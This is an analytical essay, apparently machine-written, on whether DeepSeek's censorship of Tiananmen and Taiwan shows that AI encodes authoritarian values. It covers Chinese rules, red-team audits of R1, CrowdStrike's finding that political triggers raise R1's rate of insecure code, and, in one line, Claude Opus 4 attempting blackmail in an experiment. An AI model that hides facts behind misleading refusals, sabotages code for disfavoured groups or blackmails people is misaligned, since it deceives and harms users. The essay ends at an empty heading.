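# DeepSeek's refusals on Tiananmen and Taiwan as evidence that AI encodes authoritarian values

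## The House report of April 2025 and the refusals it cited

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and within about a week the company's free app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Users soon found that the chatbot would not discuss some subjects, including the killing of protesters at Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the status of Taiwan, and Xi Jinping.

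In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which attributes DeepSeek's refusals to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The refusals soon became evidence in Congress for a broader claim, that an AI system built under an authoritarian government carries that government's values wherever people use it. A model's "values" here are dispositions that shape its behaviour across many topics, including ones it received no specific training on. A refusal is much narrower, a single reply that declines to answer or gives a canned political statement instead. The dispute is over how much the refusals can prove about the model's values.

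### What users saw

In *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek's chatbot sparks discussion about AI competition*, an Associated Press article, Leung (2025) put the same questions to DeepSeek's chatbot and its American rival, ChatGPT. Asked what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, DeepSeek's chatbot replied, "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." ChatGPT gave the background to the protests, the estimated death toll and the legacy. When asked whether Taiwan is part of China, DeepSeek's chatbot refused in a different way, by stating that Taiwan has been an integral part of China since ancient times, very close to the wording of a Chinese government document from 2022. ChatGPT described the rival positions. Asked about Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, DeepSeek's chatbot apologized and offered to "chat about math, coding, and logic problems instead", according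 to Taiwan News, which took the exchange from a WIRED screenshot that the House committee reprinted. It gave the same reply to the request "Tell me something about Taiwan".

DeepSeek's answers depended heavily on the language of the question. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, tested the app in English and Chinese for the German broadcaster DW. When asked in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the app displayed a 662-word analysis describing the island as independent in practice, then deleted it seconds later. In Chinese it gave only the official position. It also answered harmless questions in Chinese with slogans. In a reply on geography, it called Taiwan's highest mountain "the highest peak in Eastern China", and it answered a request for food tips with a paragraph on the traditional culture of the Chinese nation. Its English replies on food and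 geography were long and ordinary.

Journalists made these spot checks in the first weeks after the app became famous, asking a few dozen questions at most. The checks are good evidence that DeepSeek censored its answers, withholding or altering information on topics the Chinese state treats as sensitive. They give a fair picture of what the censorship looked like, but not of how often it happened.

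### Where censorship can enter

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) names three possible sources of the constraints on DeepSeek: the training data, later fine-tuning, and filters applied afterwards.

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. If that text leaves out an event, or describes it only in official terms, the model has little else to draw on. This can happen to any developer who collects text from a web that a state has censored. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers who fear that chatbots could make state media more persuasive because the user no longer sees where the account came from. In post-training, the developer then uses examples and rewards to shape how the model answers and which questions it refuses. A filter is separate software on the developer's servers that checks questions and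 answers and can block either, regardless of what the model would have produced.

DeepSeek's app could not have displayed 662 words on Taiwan's practical independence before they vanished if the training data had contained only the official line. The model had the information, and something outside it withdrew the text. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) later studied this kind of filtering directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in both written forms of Chinese, to five Chinese chatbot services and recorded the traffic between server and browser. They found blocking of questions, answers and web searches. Question blocking was extremely consistent in DeepSeek and three of the others. Answer blocking was much less consistent, and nearly complete answers sometimes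 reached the user's machine before the block took effect. They argue that companies facing strict enforcement add these blunter controls because post-training is unreliable and the training data is too large to purge.

DeepSeek also published R1 with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify them. The filter stays on DeepSeek's servers, but the effects of the training data and post-training are in the weights, so they carry over into every product built on them, often without the user knowing. Qiu and colleagues call this "censorship leakage". A refusal by the hosted service (DeepSeek's own app, website or programming interface) may therefore reveal nothing about a downloaded copy, and researchers have since run tests that separate the two. But Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*,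 pointed out that most of the world would use the version on servers in China, where the censorship seemed most active.

### What Chinese rules require

The basic regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and, nominally, democracy and freedom. Its operative part prohibits content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, promotes separatism or undermines national unity, among other things. A direct answer about Taiwan's status or June 1989 could plausibly violate several of these prohibitions. Article 17 requires providers whose services can sway public opinion to carry out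 a security assessment and register their algorithms. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities.

Article 2 limits the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to that public.

Technical standards set the thresholds for meeting the general duties. When R1 came out, the relevant text was *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Companies were to submit an assessment against it when they registered a service. The current standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration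 of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same main thresholds. DeepSeek helped draft it. An appendix lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of the core socialist values, and assessors check the training data and the model against the list.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
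| Answers to a bank of risky test questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

Developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and must use keyword lists or classifiers to screen what users type. The rules therefore cover all three places where censorship can enter. The 90% mark applies to the model's original output, before any other processing, so a company cannot pass just by adding a filter and has to do some post-training.

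The last row of the table covers questions that a model must not refuse, including some on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that went silent at every mention of China would therefore fail. This requirement takes the standard beyond blocking and into information guidance, the CCP's policy of steering opinion by choosing what people are told. The canned paragraphs on Taiwan look like a product of it, since a developer whose model must answer, and must not get it wrong, has good reason to give the government's answer. However, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard doubts that officials can enforce its more stringent parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

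### The committee's charges

The committee released *DeepSeek Unmasked* on 16 April 2025. Censorship is one of its four findings and takes up about two pages. The others concern user data flowing to China, the copying of American models through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and restricted Nvidia chips. The recommendations are mostly about chip exports.

The House Select Committee on China, citing a January 2025 WIRED article, says the censorship works on two levels: "automated filtering erases responses before they even appear", and "built-in biases" distort the model's behaviour as a whole. The distinction is sound. It corresponds roughly to the filter on the hosted service and to whatever training has put into the weights, although journalists who used the app saw answers erased after they had appeared. But the committee never works out which level produced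 the refusals it describes, and it calls the chatbot "fundamentally compromised from its inception", as though the filter were as deeply built in as the biases. The difference matters a great deal to anyone running a downloaded copy of R1, because the hosted service's filter does not apply to it.

A better-supported charge is that DeepSeek alters answers without disclosing it. "Beyond my current scope" is not an honest description of a legal prohibition. DeepSeek occasionally revealed the reason. When Leung asked about Winnie the Pooh, a nickname that Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi, its reply referred to Chinese law and socialist core values. But someone who reads only the final answer cannot tell what has been omitted. Qiu and colleagues compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers and found that references to government accountability and civic mobilisation often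 appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

The report's most quoted line is that Beijing is "embedding its Great Firewall into platforms Americans use every day". The Great Firewall monitors Chinese internet traffic and blocks foreign websites. The comparison describes the technique reasonably well, since Ablove and colleagues found that the chatbot services relied on the same kind of dated blocking that Chinese platforms have used for years. But it greatly overstates the effect, because the firewall cuts people off from the alternatives, while an American can ask another chatbot if DeepSeek refuses to answer.

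The committee also makes a claim about intent, calling the censorship "a calculated effort" to extend China's control over global information. Its evidence is Chinese domestic regulation, but the 2023 measures cover services to the mainland public. The committee cites nothing that shows an official telling DeepSeek to censor answers for users abroad. A company that built one service to satisfy its home regulator and then opened it to everyone would have produced the same refusals, but accusing DeepSeek of that is different from accusing it of a calculated effort to control information abroad.

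### The 85% figure

The committee gives one number, writing that "it has been reported" that the chatbot alters or suppresses its responses to topics the CCP deems sensitive "in 85% of cases". The footnote cites a blog post published on 28 January 2025 by Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing AI models. Promptfoo's chief executive, Ian Webster, wrote the post.

In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, Webster describes how Promptfoo tested R1. Promptfoo wrote some seed questions on subjects "likely to be censored by the CCP", such as Taiwanese independence, the Cultural Revolution and Xi Jinping, and used a machine to generate similar ones, for a total of 1,360 prompts, about 20 per topic. It sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to companies hosting a model, so it did not test the app that the public was downloading. Webster had noticed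 that the canned refusals arrived without the usual chain of reasoning, so he counted any reply without reasoning as censored. By that measure, R1 censored 1,156 of the prompts, or 85%.

Promptfoo therefore measured the refusal rate on questions it had picked because it expected DeepSeek to refuse them. Webster wrote that the 15% DeepSeek did not refuse "were generally not China-specific enough", which implies that the rate would have been higher with a tighter selection and lower with a looser one. When Qiu and colleagues asked R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored in the news, only 1.9% drew an outright block or a blank response, and another 11.1% drew an off-topic answer. The two studies define censorship differently, so their rates are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how much such a percentage depends on the questions and the counting rule.

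The figure therefore applies to questions on sensitive topics, not to DeepSeek's answers in general. If one in every hundred questions people ask the chatbot touched a topic like those in Promptfoo's set, then at Promptfoo's rate it would refuse fewer than one question in a hundred overall. The committee's wording keeps the restriction to sensitive topics, but the Taipei Times dropped it soon afterwards, reporting that DeepSeek altered or suppressed "up to 85 percent of responses".

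The 85% figure covers the whole prompt set, not Taiwan alone, although Taiwan News reported that the committee found DeepSeek suppresses "more than 85% of Taiwan-related content". With about 20 prompts per topic, Taiwanese independence would account for roughly 1.5% of the set, so refusing all of those prompts instead of none would change the overall rate by only about 1.5 percentage points. The one Taiwan prompt that Webster prints asks for instructions on getting around media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages, rather than for information. DeepSeek replied with a paragraph of official doctrine that calls Taiwan "an inalienable part of China".

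Promptfoo's detector may have understated DeepSeek's censorship, because it treated a reply that began with reasoning and ended in a slanted or incomplete answer as uncensored. The committee's phrase "alters or suppresses" covers more than Promptfoo measured.

Webster had promised to run the same test on American models in his next post, so the 85% figure also had no American comparison when the committee cited it. The committee asserts that American models gave "more balanced and critical perspectives" in side-by-side tests, but it doesn't report the number of questions or the scoring method. The assertion holds for the handful of questions that Leung asked, but it is less certain as a general rule. Fortune reports an Oversight Board study in which American models sometimes behaved as though the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere.

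Webster also drew a conclusion that the committee left out. He found the censorship crude and easy to get round, and speculated that DeepSeek had done "the bare minimum necessary to satisfy CCP controls", with no substantial effort to align the model "below the surface". If he was right, the post that supplies the committee's only statistic is evidence against its picture of a system "designed to serve the CCP", and *DeepSeek Unmasked* should have said so. But the support for his speculation is thin. People get round ChatGPT's restrictions too, as Ablove and colleagues point out, and few would infer that OpenAI made no serious effort. Ease of evasion shows that the refusals are unreliable, but it is weak evidence about what else post-training did to the model.

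Defenders of the committee can reasonably reply that censorship required by law matters to users however shallow it is. People who ask about June 1989 and get an apology usually won't try to get around the refusal, and those who know nothing of the subject won't notice that an answer leaves out the main facts. Webster's ability to defeat the refusals with specialised testing tools doesn't help these users. The legal duty also outlasts any particular release. Chinese providers must correct their models through further training when they discover prohibited content, and the standards call for weekly updates to the keyword lists and monthly updates to the test questions. Webster's findings from January 2025 describe one model a week after its launch, and these rules push its developer to close the gaps.

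## Jack Clark's testimony of June 2025 and the claim about values

On 25 June 2025, ten weeks after it released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the same House committee held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". One of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder and then head of policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with DeepSeek. The committee's report had accused DeepSeek of serving the Chinese state, but Clark made a much broader claim about any AI system from an authoritarian country.

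### The argument

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) started from the premise that AI systems "are a reflection of the societies that build them". He predicted that AI from authoritarian nations will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders personally prefer. As evidence, he said Anthropic had seen that models from companies like DeepSeek lacked the safety measures that Anthropic and others apply, and that "the main area where we see evidence of intervention" was in making them conform to "CCP doctrine". He concluded that America must win the race to build powerful AI, and asked for measures including tighter controls on chip exports.

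Read modestly, the prediction is that a company under an authoritarian government has to build what the government demands, so its engineers' own politics make little difference. China's 2023 measures and technical standards support this well, at least for companies that serve the mainland public. But "imbued" suggests that the models themselves have absorbed authoritarian values and will act on them even on subjects that no censor has listed. This stronger claim is much harder to establish, and it is the one that should worry an American company that downloads a DeepSeek model and never asks it about Chinese politics.

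Clark did not base either version of the claim on DeepSeek's notorious refusals, and he made no argument about what they prove. His written statement doesn't mention Tiananmen or Taiwan. In the hearing transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), nobody brings up Tiananmen, and Taiwan appears only as a place that China might invade. The closest Clark came was to remark that "many observers" had noticed R1's tendency to give pro-CCP viewpoints. When Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, put DeepSeek's output on a poster, he complained that the model had refused too little. It had agreed to write a blog post promoting anorexia, a request Claude had declined. Clark replied that DeepSeek "tests for alignment with CCP doctrine" and does nothing for safety beyond that.

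### Anthropic's tests of R1

Clark's own evidence is in an addendum to his statement. Anthropic had tested the original R1 and R1-0528, an update that DeepSeek released in late May 2025. In the test most relevant to values, Anthropic had the updated model act as an online content moderator, with minimal instructions on what criteria to use. Clark reported that the model consistently showed a bias reflecting known CCP restrictions. He added that the bias was not confined to China, as both R1 models gave harsher ratings to content that criticised human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States.

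If this finding holds up, it is better evidence of values than any refusal. Training a model only to avoid a list of forbidden topics would produce the refusals on Tiananmen, but it would not explain the harsher ratings for critics of India or America. Chinese regulations don't require companies to shield those governments, and the Chinese government regularly condemns America's human rights record. A general tendency to side with governments against their critics would explain the ratings, and it would be a value in the full sense.

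The moderator test is promising, but nobody outside Anthropic can assess it because Clark gave no numbers, prompts or sample size. He also didn't say whether R1's ratings were harsher than an American model's ratings of the same posts or than R1's own ratings of other posts. Posts about human rights violations often describe torture and killing, and a cautious moderator might mark them down for the violence alone. To rule that out, Anthropic would need to run both R1 and Claude on matched posts that blame the same abuse on a government in one version and on a company or rebel group in the other. Clark argued that evaluations should stay private so that developers can't train their models to pass them, which is a sensible reason to withhold the prompts but not the totals. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) told the committee again in September that R1 "consistently exhibited pro-CCP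 bias", but again gave no figures.

Clark was far more precise about biological weapons. Anthropic gave the models 24 expert-level questions that specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The gap is evidence of missing safeguards rather than ideology, since a careless American developer could also release a model that helps with pathogens. The result gives some support to Clark's narrower point about DeepSeek's priorities, because the company evidently put more work into political topics than into dangerous ones. But 24 questions is a small set, and the Claude models answered about half of them. In a written question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens assumed that models like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests, which Anthropic's own figures contradict. In his written answers, Clark acknowledged that the R1 models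 had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks".

### Insecure code for Tibetans and Uyghurs

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is a more detailed public test of whether R1's political slant spreads into other work. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the open weights directly, without DeepSeek's filters. It wrote 50 coding tasks and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. In one variant the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan; in others it was for a financial institution or an organisation run by Uyghurs. CrowdStrike ran every task five times under each of 121 variants, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model then scored the code for security flaws. A human checked 85 of the answers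 and found that this scoring was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

The variants did not change the programming task, so they should not have affected the quality of the code. With no trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often drew up a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur group, and R1 built a working site but left the administrator's panel open to anyone. The flaws were much milder when the site was for a football fan club.

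CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It offers emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training on something narrow changes a model's behaviour well outside that area. R1 may have learned from its political training to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and so produced worse code whenever those words appeared. If this is correct, censorship training has effects that no regulator asked for and the developer didn't intend, which gives Clark's claim some support. The spread from political questions into programming is limited, though, because the trigger is still a group or place that Beijing already treats as sensitive.

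Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its worst results, because it gave the rate for a Tibetan control system but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The suspicion is reasonable, because the worst of 121 variants will stand out partly by chance. Each variant produced only 250 answers (50 tasks run five times), so the Tibetan system's 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, where the baseline would predict 47 or 48. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but without the full results nobody can see how large they were. CrowdStrike also left out the rate for a variant "run by the Islamic State", which would help show whether R1 writes worse code for Beijing's opponents in particular or for any group it associates with trouble.

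Representative Darin LaHood, who had questioned Clark at the June hearing, told Politico that CrowdStrike's research showed the CCP "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren judged this claim not entirely justified on technical grounds. The claim also fits poorly with CrowdStrike's own explanation that the effect was an accident of training.

### Chinese and American models compared

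If authoritarian rule imbues models with its values, Chinese models should lean more authoritarian than American ones even on questions that Chinese censors don't care about. Several groups of researchers have looked for this difference.

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in English and Mandarin. It asked each model 39 survey questions about the leaders of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy, and averaged the answers on a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). The table shows how much higher each model scored democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

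| Model | Developer's home | Lead for democratic leaders, in English | The same, in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | Europe | 0.19 | 0.04 |

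In English, DeepSeek favoured democratic leaders by a wider margin than four of the five American models did. In Mandarin that preference nearly disappeared, shrinking more than any American model's did. The difference is real, and it matches the much more official tone that journalists got from DeepSeek's app in Chinese. But the European model's preference shrank even more, and its developer had no Chinese regulator to satisfy. Much of the shift therefore seems to come from the language rather than the developer's government, perhaps because so much Chinese text comes from a censored web.

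A later and broader study, *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States and concluded that a model's origin does not predict how authoritarian it is. The tests included questionnaires on obedience, punishment and tradition, practical dilemmas, and 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues. When the models answered the questionnaires in their own words, DeepSeek V3.2 gave authoritarian answers 16.7% of the time, compared with 21.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.5% for GPT-5 Mini and 52.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The margins of error are too wide to rank the models (DeepSeek's runs from about 7% to 36%), and the other Chinese model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, scored 40%. On the realistic requests, every model scored below 8%. The study is limited as a test of Clark's claim because it covers only two Chinese models, and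 only in English. A DeepSeek model was also one of three automated judges of the questionnaire answers, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed.

One study counts against a literal reading of Clark's premise that AI reflects the society that builds it. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys of moral values and compared their answers with those of several thousand Chinese and American people. All twenty models, including two of DeepSeek's, answered more like the Americans. The American tilt was about a tenth weaker in the Chinese models on one survey, and the researchers found no difference between the two groups of models on the other. Asking in Chinese or telling the models they were Chinese changed little. Clark could fairly answer that he meant China's system of government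 rather than its people's moral outlook. The surveys don't settle whether AI reflects that system, because the researchers had no Chinese people's answers about political regimes to compare with the models'.

The best support for Clark comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They had models describe political figures in six languages and scored how favourable each description was. According to Einwiller and colleagues' summary, models from authoritarian countries reflected more authoritarian opinions. This need not conflict with the questionnaire results, because a model can give more favourable descriptions of people its home government likes without giving more support to obedience in general. Taken together, the comparisons fit a set of political loyalties better than an authoritarian outlook.

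### Compliance, bias and "inescapably"

A common objection to Clark is that DeepSeek had to censor its service in China, so its refusals show what the law required and nothing about what the model values. A defender can reply that a language model has no private convictions behind its behaviour, so the motive for a slant makes no difference. That is right, but it leaves open how far the slant extends. If DeepSeek did only what compliance required, its models should be slanted on the subjects Chinese regulators care about and ordinary on the rest. The slant should also appear where no regulator asked for it if the models have authoritarian values. Most of the comparative evidence supports the compliance explanation. Anthropic's moderator test supports the other one, so the missing numbers matter a great deal.

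Another objection is that American models carry their makers' values too. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5 gave a set of policies an average approval score of 80.5 when they were presented as endorsed by the United States and 66.6 when they were presented as endorsed by China. Claude Sonnet's scores were 72.0 and 54.5. DeepSeek was the only clear exception. Western models also do not reliably reject Beijing's positions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and the French company Mistral's model all supported China's governance of Tibet, although DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side in four cases and Mistral in only two. Uren's American example is that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, insisted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

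Clark's premise implies that American models aren't neutral, and he never claimed they were. He argues that a democracy's influence on a model is better than an authoritarian state's. There is a good argument for this. No American law obliges a developer to uphold a ruling party's doctrine, and Americans are free to mock Grok in print and switch to a rival. A Chinese developer that let its model answer questions about June 1989 freely could lose its right to operate. But this argument is about who controls the slant and whether anyone can challenge it, and it doesn't show that Chinese models are authoritarian in every respect.

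"Inescapably" is the hardest word in Clark's claim to defend, because it makes the claim a prediction about every model from every authoritarian country, for as long as such countries exist. Anthropic's evidence came from two versions of one company's model. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, while the present rules last, any company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China will have to censor it. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained that most of the talk at the hearing assumed that democracy versus authoritarianism was what mattered. He called Clark's line a "Shibboleth", something witnesses now have to say to show which side they are on. That may well be why Clark offered so little evidence for such a strong claim.

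### Anthropic's interest and its later testimony

Anthropic stood to gain if the committee agreed with Clark. DeepSeek gives away models that compete with Claude, and Clark's statement combined warnings about DeepSeek with a call for wider federal use of AI and a description of Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security agencies. Representative Ashley Hinson asked him about conflicts of interest, but her question concerned his colleagues' links to the funder Open Philanthropy and to the Biden administration, not the rivalry with DeepSeek. Clark answered that the company's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology. He also volunteered findings unflattering to Anthropic, such as Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in an experiment. His interest doesn't make the moderator test wrong, but it is a good reason to want results that outsiders can check. Guzman Piedrahita and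 colleagues, who had no product to sell, published their code.

Anthropic made a different argument later that year. On 2 December 2025 its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, argued in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that it "matters enormously whether AI systems reflecting democratic values or authoritarian ones" set the global standard (Chhabra 2025, *Statement for the Record*). He listed censorship and political bias among the "well-documented risks" of CCP models, but presented no test of either. He proposed that allied countries agree on voluntary standards for trusted AI, and expected these to strengthen the preference for American models in allied markets.

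Chhabra described an American victory as an "opportunity to embed democratic values" in AI, and did not repeat the word "inescapably". His wording implies that developers must choose to build values in, rather than that a model inherits them from its country. Most of his examples, such as mass surveillance in Xinjiang, concern what a government does with AI rather than how a model tends to behave. His position is easier to defend than what Clark told the House, but DeepSeek's refusals are hardly evidence for it, because a model that discussed Tiananmen freely could be just as useful to a surveillance system.

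## Tests of where the censorship sits and whether it carries over

DeepSeek's R1 still censors its answers when someone other than DeepSeek runs it. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested the open weights without DeepSeek's filters and still got canned statements on Taiwan and apologies when they asked about Tiananmen. At least for R1, much of the censorship is therefore in the weights, a question the House committee had left open. The researchers came from two American universities and GFW Report, a group that studies the Great Firewall. The US National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded part of the work.

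### What R1 censors without the filter

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 censors and other models answer. The only existing collection they found had 1,156 prompts, apparently the ones behind the committee's 85% figure. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, because many asked for something harmful that merely had a Chinese setting. The committee had no such comparison with an American model, and this result badly weakens the 85% figure as evidence about Chinese models.

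So they built their own set, starting with 96 sensitive topics from an archive of deleted Chinese articles kept by China Digital Times, an independent news outlet. They collected questions on those topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They then removed every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030. R1's censorship rate on this set is 100% by construction, so they used 30 new questions on each topic to measure how often it censors. R1 censored all 30 on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than 90% on 86 topics.

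Only 2.7% of the censored replies to the main set were explicit refusals. The rest were canned statements favourable to China. When the researchers asked R1 to summarise or translate 1,965 censored articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they found no censorship. A model that had adopted the Party's outlook should have slanted its summaries too. R1's behaviour looks more like a trained response to direct questions, although a search for refusals and canned statements could miss a mild slant in a summary.

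DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored far less than R1. Running on Microsoft's servers, it gave canned statements to 12.92% of the 10,030 questions and explicit refusals to 0.48%. The comparison is biased against R1 because the set excludes any question that V3 would censor and R1 would answer. But R1 also censored nearly all the fresh questions, so most of the gap is probably real. DeepSeek made both models from the same base, so the extra censorship in R1 most likely came from post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports similar evidence for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, whose internal activity on China-sensitive prompts differed sharply before and after post-training. Meta's Llama 2 showed no such difference.

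Another Alibaba model, QwQ-32B, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when Naseh and colleagues ran it themselves. Alibaba's web version of the model was much stricter. Two companies under the same regulations evidently put the censorship in different places, so testing one Chinese model's app or weights is a poor guide to another's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as "neither a thin detachable mask on a neutral core nor an immutable essence", which fits these results well.

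### Reasoning and answers

Qiu and colleagues took the 646 topics in their audit from the same China Digital Times archive and questioned R1 about them in Chinese through DeepSeek's API. In the 72 cases they counted as off-topic, R1's written reasoning discussed the topic, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. These cases mostly concerned criticism of China's leaders or calls for collective action. On 20 unrelated topics, such as the 2023 wildfires in Maui, R1 gave no blocked or off-topic replies.

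To see what R1 had removed elsewhere, they fed its reasoning to V3 and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words such as "transparency" and "government", and more often included "innovation" and "enhance", which the Party newspaper *People's Daily* uses frequently. This part of the audit is weaker because V3 censors too, and two models will word the same answer differently anyway. Two of the most common missing words, "dimension" and "core", look like matters of style. The 72 off-topic answers are better evidence, and *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise treats Chinese open-weight models as withholding facts they know about Tiananmen, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs.

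The audit's overall rate of about 13%, counting blocked and off-topic replies together, is hard to reconcile with the rates above 90% in *R1dacted*. Different counting rules don't fully explain the gap, because R1 produced reasoning on nearly every topic in the audit but none in the replies that Naseh and colleagues counted as censored. The wording may matter more, since "Please comment on this social issue" is closer to a writing task than to a direct question. Many of the audit's topics were also broad, such as public health.

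### Chinese and American models on the same questions

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests AI models for the government. In September 2025 it reported that three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI used 190 open-ended questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and found the censorship in both English and Chinese. CAISI scored each model by the average percentage of CCP talking points it went along with per question, which captures slanted answers that a count of refusals would miss.

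However, "four times as many" could describe 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. In December 2025, CAISI published percentages for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It went along with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Even in Chinese, both models did not go along with roughly three-quarters of the talking points. CAISI had enlarged the question set since September, so these scores can't be compared with the September ones. A 2026 CAISI evaluation includes tests of abstract reasoning, hacking and translating programs between programming languages, none of which would detect censorship. The 2025 scores don't show how censored newer models such as DeepSeek V4 are.

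Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked whether censored training data could explain why Chinese and American models differ. They put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave completely inaccurate answers only 8% of the time, which is within the American range.

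They give three arguments against training data as the whole explanation. If the models had merely absorbed censored Chinese text, they should refuse much less in English, but the language of the question mattered far less than whether the model was Chinese or American. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which would not have happened if the Chinese models were simply worse or more cautious in general. Finally, ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's 2023 rules took effect.

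The comparison with less sensitive questions is the most convincing of these, because it shows that the refusals follow the censor's priorities. ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu suggest that its academic origins may explain its openness. They also say their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023. All the questions went through programming interfaces, so filters may account for some of the refusals. Censored data probably contributes something, as Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt argue in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025).

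### Other languages and other countries

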